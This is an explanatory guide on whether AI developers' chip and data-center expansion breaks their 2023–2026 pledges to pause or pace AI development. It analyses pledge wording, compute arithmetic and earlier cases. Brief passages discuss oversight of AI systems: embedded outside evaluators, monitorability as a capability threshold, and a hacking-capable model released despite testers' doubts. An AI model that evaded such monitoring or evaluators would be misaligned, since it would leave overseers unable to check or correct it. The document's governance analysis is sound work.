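# How to judge an AI developer's compute expansion against its promise to pause or cut back

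## Training compute and why promises about it are disputed

Training compute is the arithmetic that chips perform to train an AI model. The companies that build the most capable models buy and rent hundreds of thousands of chips, both to train models and to run the finished ones. Several of these companies, including Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), have promised in varying words to pause, slow or limit the development of more powerful AI. Critics doubt that a company can mean such a promise while it signs contracts for far more chips than it has. But the company may also use the new chips to serve customers, and it can promise to slow development without promising to reduce its total compute.

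The word "compute" adds to the confusion because it can mean either the computing work that chips do or their capacity to do it. Promises mostly concern the work, while contracts concern the capacity. A developer can double its capacity and still train less, or train more without adding chips.

### Chips, data centers and gigawatts

Most AI computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chiefly Nvidia's, and on rival chips such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. These chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the nonprofit research institute's guide to how it estimates the size of data centers, defines one H100-equivalent as a peak of 1.979×10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the coarse format that most large training runs use. A chip with twice that peak counts as two H100-equivalents.

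Nvidia's standard rack of AI chips holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The largest AI data centers hold thousands of these racks. The industry measures their size in gigawatts (GW) because where a company can build one depends largely on electricity. One gigawatt is about the average demand of Seattle. The figure can refer to the computing equipment alone or to the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI found across 99 sites that the whole facility needs 20 to 50% more power than the computing equipment.

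Epoch AI puts the cost of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion and its construction time at around two years. It expects the site to eventually reach a peak speed of 2×10^21 operations a second, equivalent to about a million H100s. That is more than 250 times the speed of the machine on which OpenAI trained GPT-4. The largest AI data center in August 2024 had the capacity of about 80,000 H100s, and by Epoch AI's count the record has doubled every seven months since.

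### How FLOP measure a training run

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as the multiplication of two numbers. The usual measure of a training run's size is its total FLOP, because that total does not depend on how many chips did the work or for how long. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP on about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

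Converting capacity into training runs takes one multiplication and one division. No chip keeps up its peak speed through a long run: it waits for data from other chips, and parts break. Suppose that each H100-equivalent delivers 4×10^14 useful FLOP a second, about a fifth of its peak. A million of them then deliver

10^6 × 4×10^14 = 4×10^20 FLOP per second,

and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 ÷ (4×10^20) = 250,000 seconds,

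or just under three days. The same sum gives the other times below.

| Size of the run | On 100,000 H100-equivalents | On 1,000,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 5×10^26 FLOP (about Grok 4) | 145 days | 14 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 289 days | 29 days |

The rate of 4×10^14 useful FLOP per chip per second is an assumption, and developers differ in how much useful computation they get from their chips. One outside estimate suggests the rate is close. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of the roughly 500,000 GPUs that OpenAI had at the start of 2025, for three months. That is about 5×10^14 useful FLOP per chip per second. The table also assumes that a single run can use all the chips at once. This would be harder for a developer whose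 million chips are spread across several sites, because links between distant sites add points of failure.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, according to the company's own figures in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A site as large as Abilene could therefore repeat the training of most of them in under three days each, or about 3% of a quarter. The data centers that Epoch AI tracks typically draw only 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, partly because equipment stands idle, so a run of this size could go unnoticed within the usual unused capacity. Total capacity is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular run took place, although it shows what a developer could train.

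### From pretraining to inference

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest, teaches the model to predict text. Researchers track its progress by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

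A limit on one training stage leaves the other unrestricted, and RL alone can improve a model a lot. According to figures from Kaplan reported by IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had practically the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, and o3's was 0.902. Yet on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one score, the three models scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. A company that stopped all pretraining could evidently keep improving its models for some time.

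Pauses can be just as selective. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had stopped RL for two weeks on models intended for release while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also said that its largest planned training run remained on hold. Readers would have learned very little from the word "pause" alone about which chips had stopped doing which work.

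Researchers also run experiments to test a method before the company commits to it at full size. Running a finished model is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but customers ask for a great many answers. Developers also run models internally to write code and help build later models. R&D compute covers training, experiments and this internal use, but not serving customers. Tom's Hardware calculated from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale that serving customers took at most 27% of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2026 (*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

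Developers use much the same chips for all of this. Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Training therefore competes with inference for chips, and You thought it would have been "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to give half its GPUs to one run when customers and experiments needed them. But chips that a company bought to serve customers can also train a model later, so the stated purpose of an expansion is, by itself, weak evidence of how the company will use it.

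### Why companies order capacity so early

The sites that Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation (GlobeSt, 2026). xAI is an exception, reportedly building its Colossus 1 cluster in 122 days after being told it would take two years. Most developers still have to order capacity based on forecasts. Anthropic, according to its prospectus, has purchased capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

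A company that underestimates demand buys too few chips and has to turn customers away, while one that overestimates it may not survive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer that if he bought compute for $1 trillion of annual revenue and only $800 billion came in, nothing could save him from bankruptcy, according to Fortune (2026). Much of the spending is also hard to undo. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays whether or not it uses the capacity, and such contracts reportedly cover about 80% of Anthropic's roughly $518 billion in commitments (Observer, *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market*, 2026).

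When a company promises restraint, chips it ordered a year earlier are still on their way. It cannot easily send them back, so their arrival is weak evidence of bad faith. Contracts it signs after the promise are better evidence. Anthropic has both kinds of commitment. Its largest agreement with Amazon dates from April 2026, five months before Amodei called for a slower pace. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic concluded or amended its agreements with SpaceXAI (the former xAI, now part of SpaceX) between May and October. Anthropic expected all of the SpaceXAI capacity by December 2026, only months after signing. Renting existing capacity can be faster than building it, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which opened in 2024. Long lead times therefore explain part of Anthropic's build-out, but part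 of it was a new decision.

### The statements of September 2026

On the morning of September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower gains in AI capabilities. Within nine hours, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly backed it, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They endorsed "pacing", the industry's word for slowing capability gains without halting them.

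The compute build-out did not slow. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. It also reports that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. The spending figure is more relevant to the promise, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. A surge in chip shipments therefore does not necessarily mean a surge in compute at any one of them.

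People explained the contrast in different ways. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that a refusal would show their appeal was a bid for rules that favor incumbents. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, noted that a coordinated slowdown could ease the companies' finances, but found no public evidence that cost had motivated them. Customer demand could also explain the contrast. Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it can supply, and a company in that position might sincerely want both slower progress in new models and more chips to run its existing ones. The known facts fit all of these explanations, so motive is a poor starting point for judging a developer's expansion.

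### Three separate questions

In public arguments, people tend to conflate three questions: whether the company broke its promise, whether the promise was worth much, and whether anyone outside the company can tell. The answers can easily differ.

Whether a company's compute expansion breaks its promise depends on exactly what it promised. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he called a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Adding chips at Anthropic does not contradict either statement, but it would count heavily against a company that had promised to hold its capacity at last year's level.

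The worth of a promise depends on how much it changes what the developer does. If a developer pledges to start no training run above 10^27 FLOP for six months but had no such run planned, it will keep its promise without changing anything. A developer that pledges to stop all training for six months and resumes after five has broken its promise, but it has still given up five months of training.

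Outsiders have trouble getting the evidence to check these promises. Satellite pictures show buildings and cooling equipment, but even a perfect analysis of a site sometimes can't establish who uses it or how much of it they use, as Epoch AI admits of its own estimates. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had delayed a training run, *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date. Its writer still believed that something had moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators with continuing, employee-like access. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution doubts that this is enough on its own. She told the Associated Press, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, that such auditing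 would remain voluntary and under the companies' control until they settle and publish the details.

To judge a particular case, an evaluator first establishes what the promise covers, what baseline it uses, and how similar promises have fared. The evaluator then looks at the size and timing of the expansion and the likely use of the new chips. The same plan may comply with one kind of limit and violate another, so it has to be compared with each. The evaluator can then estimate how much development would actually slow, and check compliance through records, auditors and measurements in the data center.

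## Reading what was promised

People arguing over an AI developer's chip contracts often start from a word they remember from a headline, such as "pause" or "slow". The full promise may limit something other than chips, or depend on a condition that has not been met. Eight questions help to establish what the developer promised.

### Eight questions to put to a pledge

1. Whom does it bind? A company can bind itself. Employees who sign a letter cannot bind their employer, and a chief executive who writes that "we" must slow down may mean the company or the whole industry.
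2. Which quantity does it limit? Candidates include the number of chips, the size of training runs, the abilities of a model and what customers may use.
3. Against what baseline? A promise to use "less" could mean less than last year, less than today or less than the company had planned. Outsiders can estimate the first two, but only the company knows its plan.
4. From when to when? Without a start date, a developer can always say that the period has yet to begin. Without an end date, nobody can tell a completed pause from an abandoned one.
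5. On what condition? If a pledge binds only once rivals do the same, a developer that carries on in the meantime breaks nothing.
6. What does it exempt? A developer may exempt safety research, small experiments or contracts it has already signed. Exempting safety research is sensible, but the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.
7. Who decides whether the developer has complied? The company may judge itself, or leave it to an outside evaluator or a regulator. Of these, only the regulator can fine anyone.
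8. How can the developer withdraw it? A company can rewrite a policy on its own website in an afternoon. Some policies state the grounds in advance. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, recounts that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

The verb also needs careful reading. "We will" makes a promise, "we would" depends on something else, and "we must" gives an opinion about what is necessary. In July 2026, Altman told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). In September, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Neither statement commits a company to a date or an amount.

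### How one word changes the verdict

Suppose a developer had 100,000 H100-equivalents a year ago and has 200,000 now. It signs a contract for another 150,000, which will arrive within a year and be used to serve customers. It postpones its next big pretraining run by six months but continues reinforcement learning on its existing models at the same scale. Whether it has kept its promise depends on the wording it published.

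If the company wrote "We will pause training for six months", it has broken its promise, because reinforcement learning is training. If it wrote "We will pause frontier training for six months", it may have kept its promise, because the postponed run is plausibly the only one that counts as frontier training. A critic could still object that reinforcement learning on the company's best model is frontier training too, so a careful pledge would name the stages of training or the size of run it covers.

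The developer also keeps a promise that reads "We will not increase our training compute", since the new chips go to customers. If the promise left out the word "training", the same contract would break it as soon as the chips started running, even if no researcher ever used them.

Of the words that can be added to a promise to cut compute, "growth" makes it the hardest to judge. This developer plainly breaks "We will reduce our compute", but whether it breaks "We will reduce the growth of our compute" depends on how growth is measured. Last year it doubled its capacity by adding 100,000 chips, which is growth of 100%. Adding 150,000 to the resulting 200,000 is growth of only 75%, even though it is the company's largest purchase ever. The company could truthfully announce that it had kept its promise, because growth has slowed in percentage terms.

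### Capacity, training, capability and release

The pledges that developers and their critics argue about limit four different things, and each kind of limit has its own gaps.

A limit on capacity restricts how many chips a developer can use, so it holds back service to customers along with research. The developer could still move chips from serving customers to training, and train a larger model than before while staying under the limit.

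A limit on training restricts only some of the work a developer's chips do. Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT or Claude as they do today. A developer can therefore limit training and still add chips, provided the new ones serve customers. A training limit also may not restrict the release of models. By Rodriguez's account, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The outside testers then told the company that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

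A limit on capability restricts what a model can do, so it covers gains from better algorithms, which a limit on the size of training runs would miss. But a developer can measure a model's abilities properly only after training at least part of it. At the United Nations Security Council in September 2026, Altman suggested a test that would apply before training. According to ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, he said that developers should not train a system unless they can make a strong case that it will remain under human control. Applying this rule requires a forecast, and the developer is best placed to make it.

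A limit on release restricts who may use the finished model. Musk prefers this kind of limit. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The same article describes Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* as an argument for government power to intervene in the deployment of risky systems, which is also a limit on release.

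Release limits do little about the danger that worries these companies most, AI that speeds up the development of better AI, because a developer can still use an unreleased model in its own research. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reported that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even a much smaller gain would mean that an unreleased model can help a developer build the next one sooner.

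### What companies took on themselves

Some texts commit a company regardless of what others do. An early example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, accepted at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds in it at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds.

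As written, this promise is strong because it covers development as well as release, so it could stop a training run, and it does not depend on what rivals do. Its weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards suffice. The commitments are also voluntary and do not limit compute. A company can double its chips without breaking the commitments, unless it uses the chips on a model that its own framework rules out.

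Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) is far more specific about outside evaluators than about the pace of AI development. He sets out three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first. First, the company would embed evaluators from an organization such as METR, who would check whether it follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both training and finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

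Anthropic could therefore double its chips and train its largest model yet while fully keeping that commitment. It would break the commitment by shutting the evaluators out. thezvi makes a similar complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in but have not given them the full access of an employee, partly because the companies have intellectual property to hide. The complaint best supported by Amodei's text is therefore about evaluators' access rather than chips.

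The other chief executives committed to less. Altman said that OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access. Musk first responded, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judged that neither man had fully endorsed the plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also expressed support, but mentions only Altman promising to admit evaluators. Two months earlier, Hassabis had called for an international standards body to help set protocols for new models, as Gold reported. Anyone who later accuses all four men of breaking a promise to slow down would have trouble showing that they all made one.

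The November sequel goes further. In it, Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise covers all of Anthropic's development and does not depend on rivals stopping too. But it takes effect only if Anthropic's leaders change their minds, and they have strong commercial reasons not to. The review by thezvi raises the same difficulty, pointing out that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic would notice in time if building AI safely were impossible, and would then stop. To show that Anthropic had broken the promise, an outsider would need evidence of what its leaders believed.

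### Promises that wait for rivals

Of the 2026 texts, *When AI builds itself* comes closest to a pledge to pause. Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems existed that let developers verify that others around the world had really stopped or slowed, and if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. This wording is weaker than a promise because it only predicts what the company would do.

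Anthropic justified waiting by arguing that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever continued in secret while others paused could take the lead. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows that rivals can verify limits on each other's weapons, but treaties of that kind took decades of building trust and equipment. Anthropic conceded that one company could pause immediately on its own, but said this would mostly change who was in front.

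Critics doubted that the conditions would ever hold. Fortune (2026) considered a pause agreement among the leading developers unlikely, with three of them preparing to go public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called the proposal an extremely complex form of arms control. Gary Marcus, a researcher quoted in Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, said that Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take, and called it "cost-free" rhetoric.

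Marcus is right that the conditional sentence commits Anthropic to nothing until its conditions are met, and signing a chip contract before then can't contradict it. But the same essay also makes promises that apply immediately. Anthropic said that its research arm would work on the verification systems a pause needs, and that it would convene policymakers, researchers and rival companies in the coming months. Anyone can check whether it did. If the company spends little on verification while its compute spending multiplies, that would support Marcus's reading, though Anthropic would still not have broken a promise to pause.

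Companies also loosen earlier promises by making them depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's framework allows this, and Dawn's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control* reports that Anthropic weakened a safety pledge in February 2026 so that it no longer has to withhold a potentially dangerous model once competitors have nearly caught up. Each company can then cite the others to justify loosening its promises. Rodriguez observes that even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer, none wants to go first.

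The second and third steps of Amodei's September plan also depend on governments, and the first reactions were negative. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". By November Amodei could point to some progress. The White House had reached an accord with the industry that recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, and it had arranged a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Both measures help people monitor AI development, but neither comes close to an agreed limit on its speed.

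### Requests and principles

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter of July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it sets no limits, although its signatories include Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter appeared with 1,171 signatures and later passed 1,300. By one tally, the signatories made up about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nearly 10% of Anthropic's.

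The signatories' views differ considerably. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Dean Ball wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that the world needed a plan for one. Both could sign because the letter leaves out the point on which they disagree. The newsletter writer thezvi praises this as skilled drafting in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The article also quotes at length Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who finds the drafting evasive and singles out the statement that society "may need" the option to buy time.

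OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter in equally guarded terms. OpenAI said that AI might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. A critic can't use an endorsement like that to object to a chip order placed the next day.

By late November OpenAI had moved from tools to limits. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes two principles for standards that all developers would share. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it crosses each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI thinks the test for the first threshold should be monitorability, or how well people can keep track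 of what a model is doing.

This is a limit on capability measured against human ability, which OpenAI expects to change. The company gives no figure for the first threshold and no date. It leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

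OpenAI suggests perplexity as a measure, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is the exponential of the pretraining loss, so the two rise and fall together. On Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, although o1 was much more capable. A threshold based on perplexity alone would have rated them about equal. OpenAI would therefore have to rely heavily on the other evaluations, which it has yet to specify.

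The same post describes one concrete act. OpenAI writes that in September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". This report of a past pause is evidence of what OpenAI is willing to do, but it is not a promise to pause again.

### What the texts limit and what they leave free

| Text | What it limits | When the limit applies | What it leaves free |
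|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Development and release of models with intolerable risks | When safeguards cannot bring the risk below the company's own threshold | Number of chips; any training the company judges acceptable |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Frontier development | When rivals verifiably slow or stop | Everything until then |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing; it is a request for tools | Does not arise | Everything |
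| Amodei, September 2026 | Pace of capability gains, with no figure; Anthropic's firm commitment is to admit evaluators | Evaluators at once; shared limits after an agreement | Chips, training runs and releases, until an agreement |
| Replies of Altman, Musk and Hassabis, September 2026 | Nothing; Altman also promises to admit evaluators | No date for any slowdown | Chips, training runs and releases |
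| OpenAI, November 2026 | How capable models become relative to people | At thresholds that developers have yet to agree | Chips, service to customers, and training below the threshold |

None of these texts contains a promise to cap or cut a developer's total compute. A critic who says that a new data center breaks one of them has to assume that slower gains in capability require less training, that less training requires fewer chips, and that a company that meant what it wrote would therefore buy fewer. Each assumption is plausible but can be wrong. Gains can slow because a developer spends longer on testing, and a developer that trains less can use the freed chips to serve paying customers.

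News coverage makes such inferences easier. Three outlets covered Anthropic's June essay under different headlines. Reuters' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) is close to what the company wrote. In Dawn's headline, Anthropic urged AI labs to pause, and in Outlook Business's, it asked rivals to slow down, though Anthropic had written that it would be good for the world to have the option. In July, Gold's report for CNN began by saying that employees had "urged the US government to slow the pace" of AI, and quoted their actual request, which was for tools, in the next sentence. Someone who read only the headlines could sincerely believe that these companies had promised restraint and then gone back on it.

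According to ANI, The Washington Post noted in the autumn that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models despite their public calls to slow down. This is a fair point and affects how seriously to take those calls, since a company that thinks progress is dangerously fast might be expected to act on that belief. But neither company had promised to hold back its releases, so the point does not show that either broke a promise.

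### The complaint that "pacing" has no calendar

A pace needs a unit of time, and several readers have complained that the companies never supply one. thezvi begins a review of Amodei's November essay by asking what concrete steps pacing requires and which are under way. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) writes that all of Amodei's proposals have "the vague shape of a good idea" but fail in the details. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, even Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had to ask what "pace" means before they could assess the employees' letter, though they want governments to prepare for a slowdown.

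The missing baseline is as serious a problem as the missing dates. Suppose models gained 10 points on some test of ability last year and would gain 30 this year because AI now speeds up research. A developer that holds the gain to 20 has slowed by a third relative to the forecast, even though it is moving twice as fast as last year. Amodei seems to be measuring against the forecast. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and that after a slowdown progress "will still seem fast". But nobody outside the company can check how fast it would otherwise have advanced, so a developer could describe almost any speed as pacing.

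Defenders reply that a date would be premature. Fist and Khan are unsure whether automated AI research will be as risky as the companies say, and they recommend measures that would do little harm if the fears are overblown. Building the means to slow down is one such measure. Setting a start date now would assume an answer to a question they think is still open.

Amodei's definition of pacing suggests a second reply. He describes it as companies taking "adequate time to align and safeguard their models", with outside evaluators to confirm that they have. On this view, a developer should decide when to move on based on the state of the safety work. A fixed six-month pause could end before that work was finished or continue after it was. Amodei also argues that laws take too long for companies to wait for them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes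 him as saying that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, and that permanent evaluators would make those standards verifiable.

The first reply is a good defense of the employees' letter, since a request for tools doesn't need to set a date for using them. The second works less well for a company's own restraint. A condition can replace a date only if someone outside the company can declare that it has not been met and enforce that judgment. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties on the bank. In a longer article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that the company calling for a slower race is currently winning it.

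Anthropic had set a stricter test in June, writing that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The three steps Amodei listed in September provide people who could watch a slowdown, but no trigger for one and no point at which it would end. In November he did give durations, which an evaluator inside the company could check, for two of Anthropic's own measures: a delay of at least six weeks to one training run and a 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to develop others.

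## What became of earlier promises

AI companies and their leaders have made statements about restraint since 2023, and enough time has passed to judge some of them. Critics of new pledges often cite three: the open letter that Elon Musk signed while setting up an AI company, OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research, and the pause clause in Anthropic's safety policy. Each had a weakness that a careful reader could have found on the day it was published by asking whom the text bound, what baseline it used or who could withdraw it.

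### The 2023 letter and Elon Musk

Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, called on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and the letter called on governments to impose one if the labs could not arrange it quickly. It quoted OpenAI's earlier statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit "the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models", and responded that "that point is now". By early May more than 27,000 people had signed, including Elon Musk, who then ran SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter.

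No such pause followed, and Musk had already started a competitor. According to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*, a state business filing named him as director of X.AI Corporation and gave its founding date as March 9. The letter was dated 13 days later. In April, SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk secretly working on AI despite calling for six-month development pause* (2023) relayed an Insider report that Twitter had recently bought about 10,000 GPUs and hired AI specialists, some from DeepMind. Fortune (2023) reported that when Musk launched xAI publicly in July, the investor Reid Hoffman said he looked "a little bit askance" at someone who signed a call for a pause while trying to speed up his own effort. Hoffman had a competing interest as a co-founder of the rival startup Inflection AI.

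Musk may not have made a promise that he could break, because the open letter he signed calls on "all AI labs" to act but does not commit its signatories to stopping anything. Many of them were professors who had no AI development to stop. The organizers also said in Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that not all signatories agreed with them completely, so a signature does not prove that the signer accepted every sentence.

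On the other hand, "all AI labs" includes the signer's own, so Musk could expect questions if his lab didn't pause. He had a decent answer, because the letter asked for a pause that covered everyone who mattered, and the other labs didn't pause either. His signature committed him at most to joining such a pause if it happened.

Musk never faced that test and did not expect to. In June he said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to the pause (Mollman, 2023). This remark damages his case more than the GPUs do, because a person who is sure a condition will never be met gives up nothing by accepting it.

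Even if the letter had bound Musk, he could have founded the company, hired the staff and bought the chips, because none of that is training. A limit at the level of the best existing model also leaves everyone below it free to catch up, so it would have restricted OpenAI, which had GPT-4, far more than a newcomer with no released model. The letter also gave no measure of "more powerful", such as FLOP or test scores, so a lab near the limit would have had to decide for itself whether it had crossed it. Musk broke no promise by buying GPUs, but his signature was poor evidence that he would hold back.

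### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team, Superalignment, and a goal of learning within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

The team lasted ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed the team's much smaller allocation every quarter, and the company's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the group of about 25 people.

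The evidence that the team got far less compute than it expected is fairly strong. Kahn's sources were anonymous and disagreed about when the trouble began. Most said it grew worse after the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever had taken part, while one said it went back to the start. But Leike complained publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

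It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the company never explained how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1 or 2% at first and most of the total in the last year. Under the last of these schedules, OpenAI could have claimed in May 2024 to be on track, since the four years do not end until July 2027.

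It was also unclear who would receive the compute. OpenAI promised it to the problem of aligning superintelligence, called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many teams to contribute. It could therefore have counted related work elsewhere in the company toward the promise. The word "secured" might also cover chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, and the announcement gave no total from which outsiders could calculate the amount promised. On a generous reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the promise, but that reading is hard to reconcile with its decisions to turn down the team's requests and then close the team.

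The words "secured to date" would have weakened the promise even if OpenAI had delivered every chip, because they fix the amount at a share of what the company had secured by July 2023, however much it grows afterward. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that OpenAI had secured 100,000 H100-equivalents by then. The promised 20% would be 20,000 chips. If total capacity grows by a factor of g each year, those chips make up 20% ÷ g^t of it after t years.

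| Years after the promise | Total capacity, doubling yearly | Share of 20,000 chips | Total capacity, tripling yearly | Share of 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 20% | 100,000 | 20% |
| 1 | 200,000 | 10% | 300,000 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 400,000 | 5% | 900,000 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 2.5% | 2,700,000 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 1,600,000 | 1.25% | 8,100,000 | 0.25% |

The safety work's share of all the computing done over the four years is somewhat larger, because the early years count too. If capacity doubles at the end of each year, the company has 100,000, 200,000, 400,000 and then 800,000 chips, for a total of 1.5 million chip-years. Holding 20,000 chips throughout uses 80,000 chip-years, or 5.3%. If the promise is read as 5% a year, the safety work gets 5,000 chips throughout, or 1.3% of the total.

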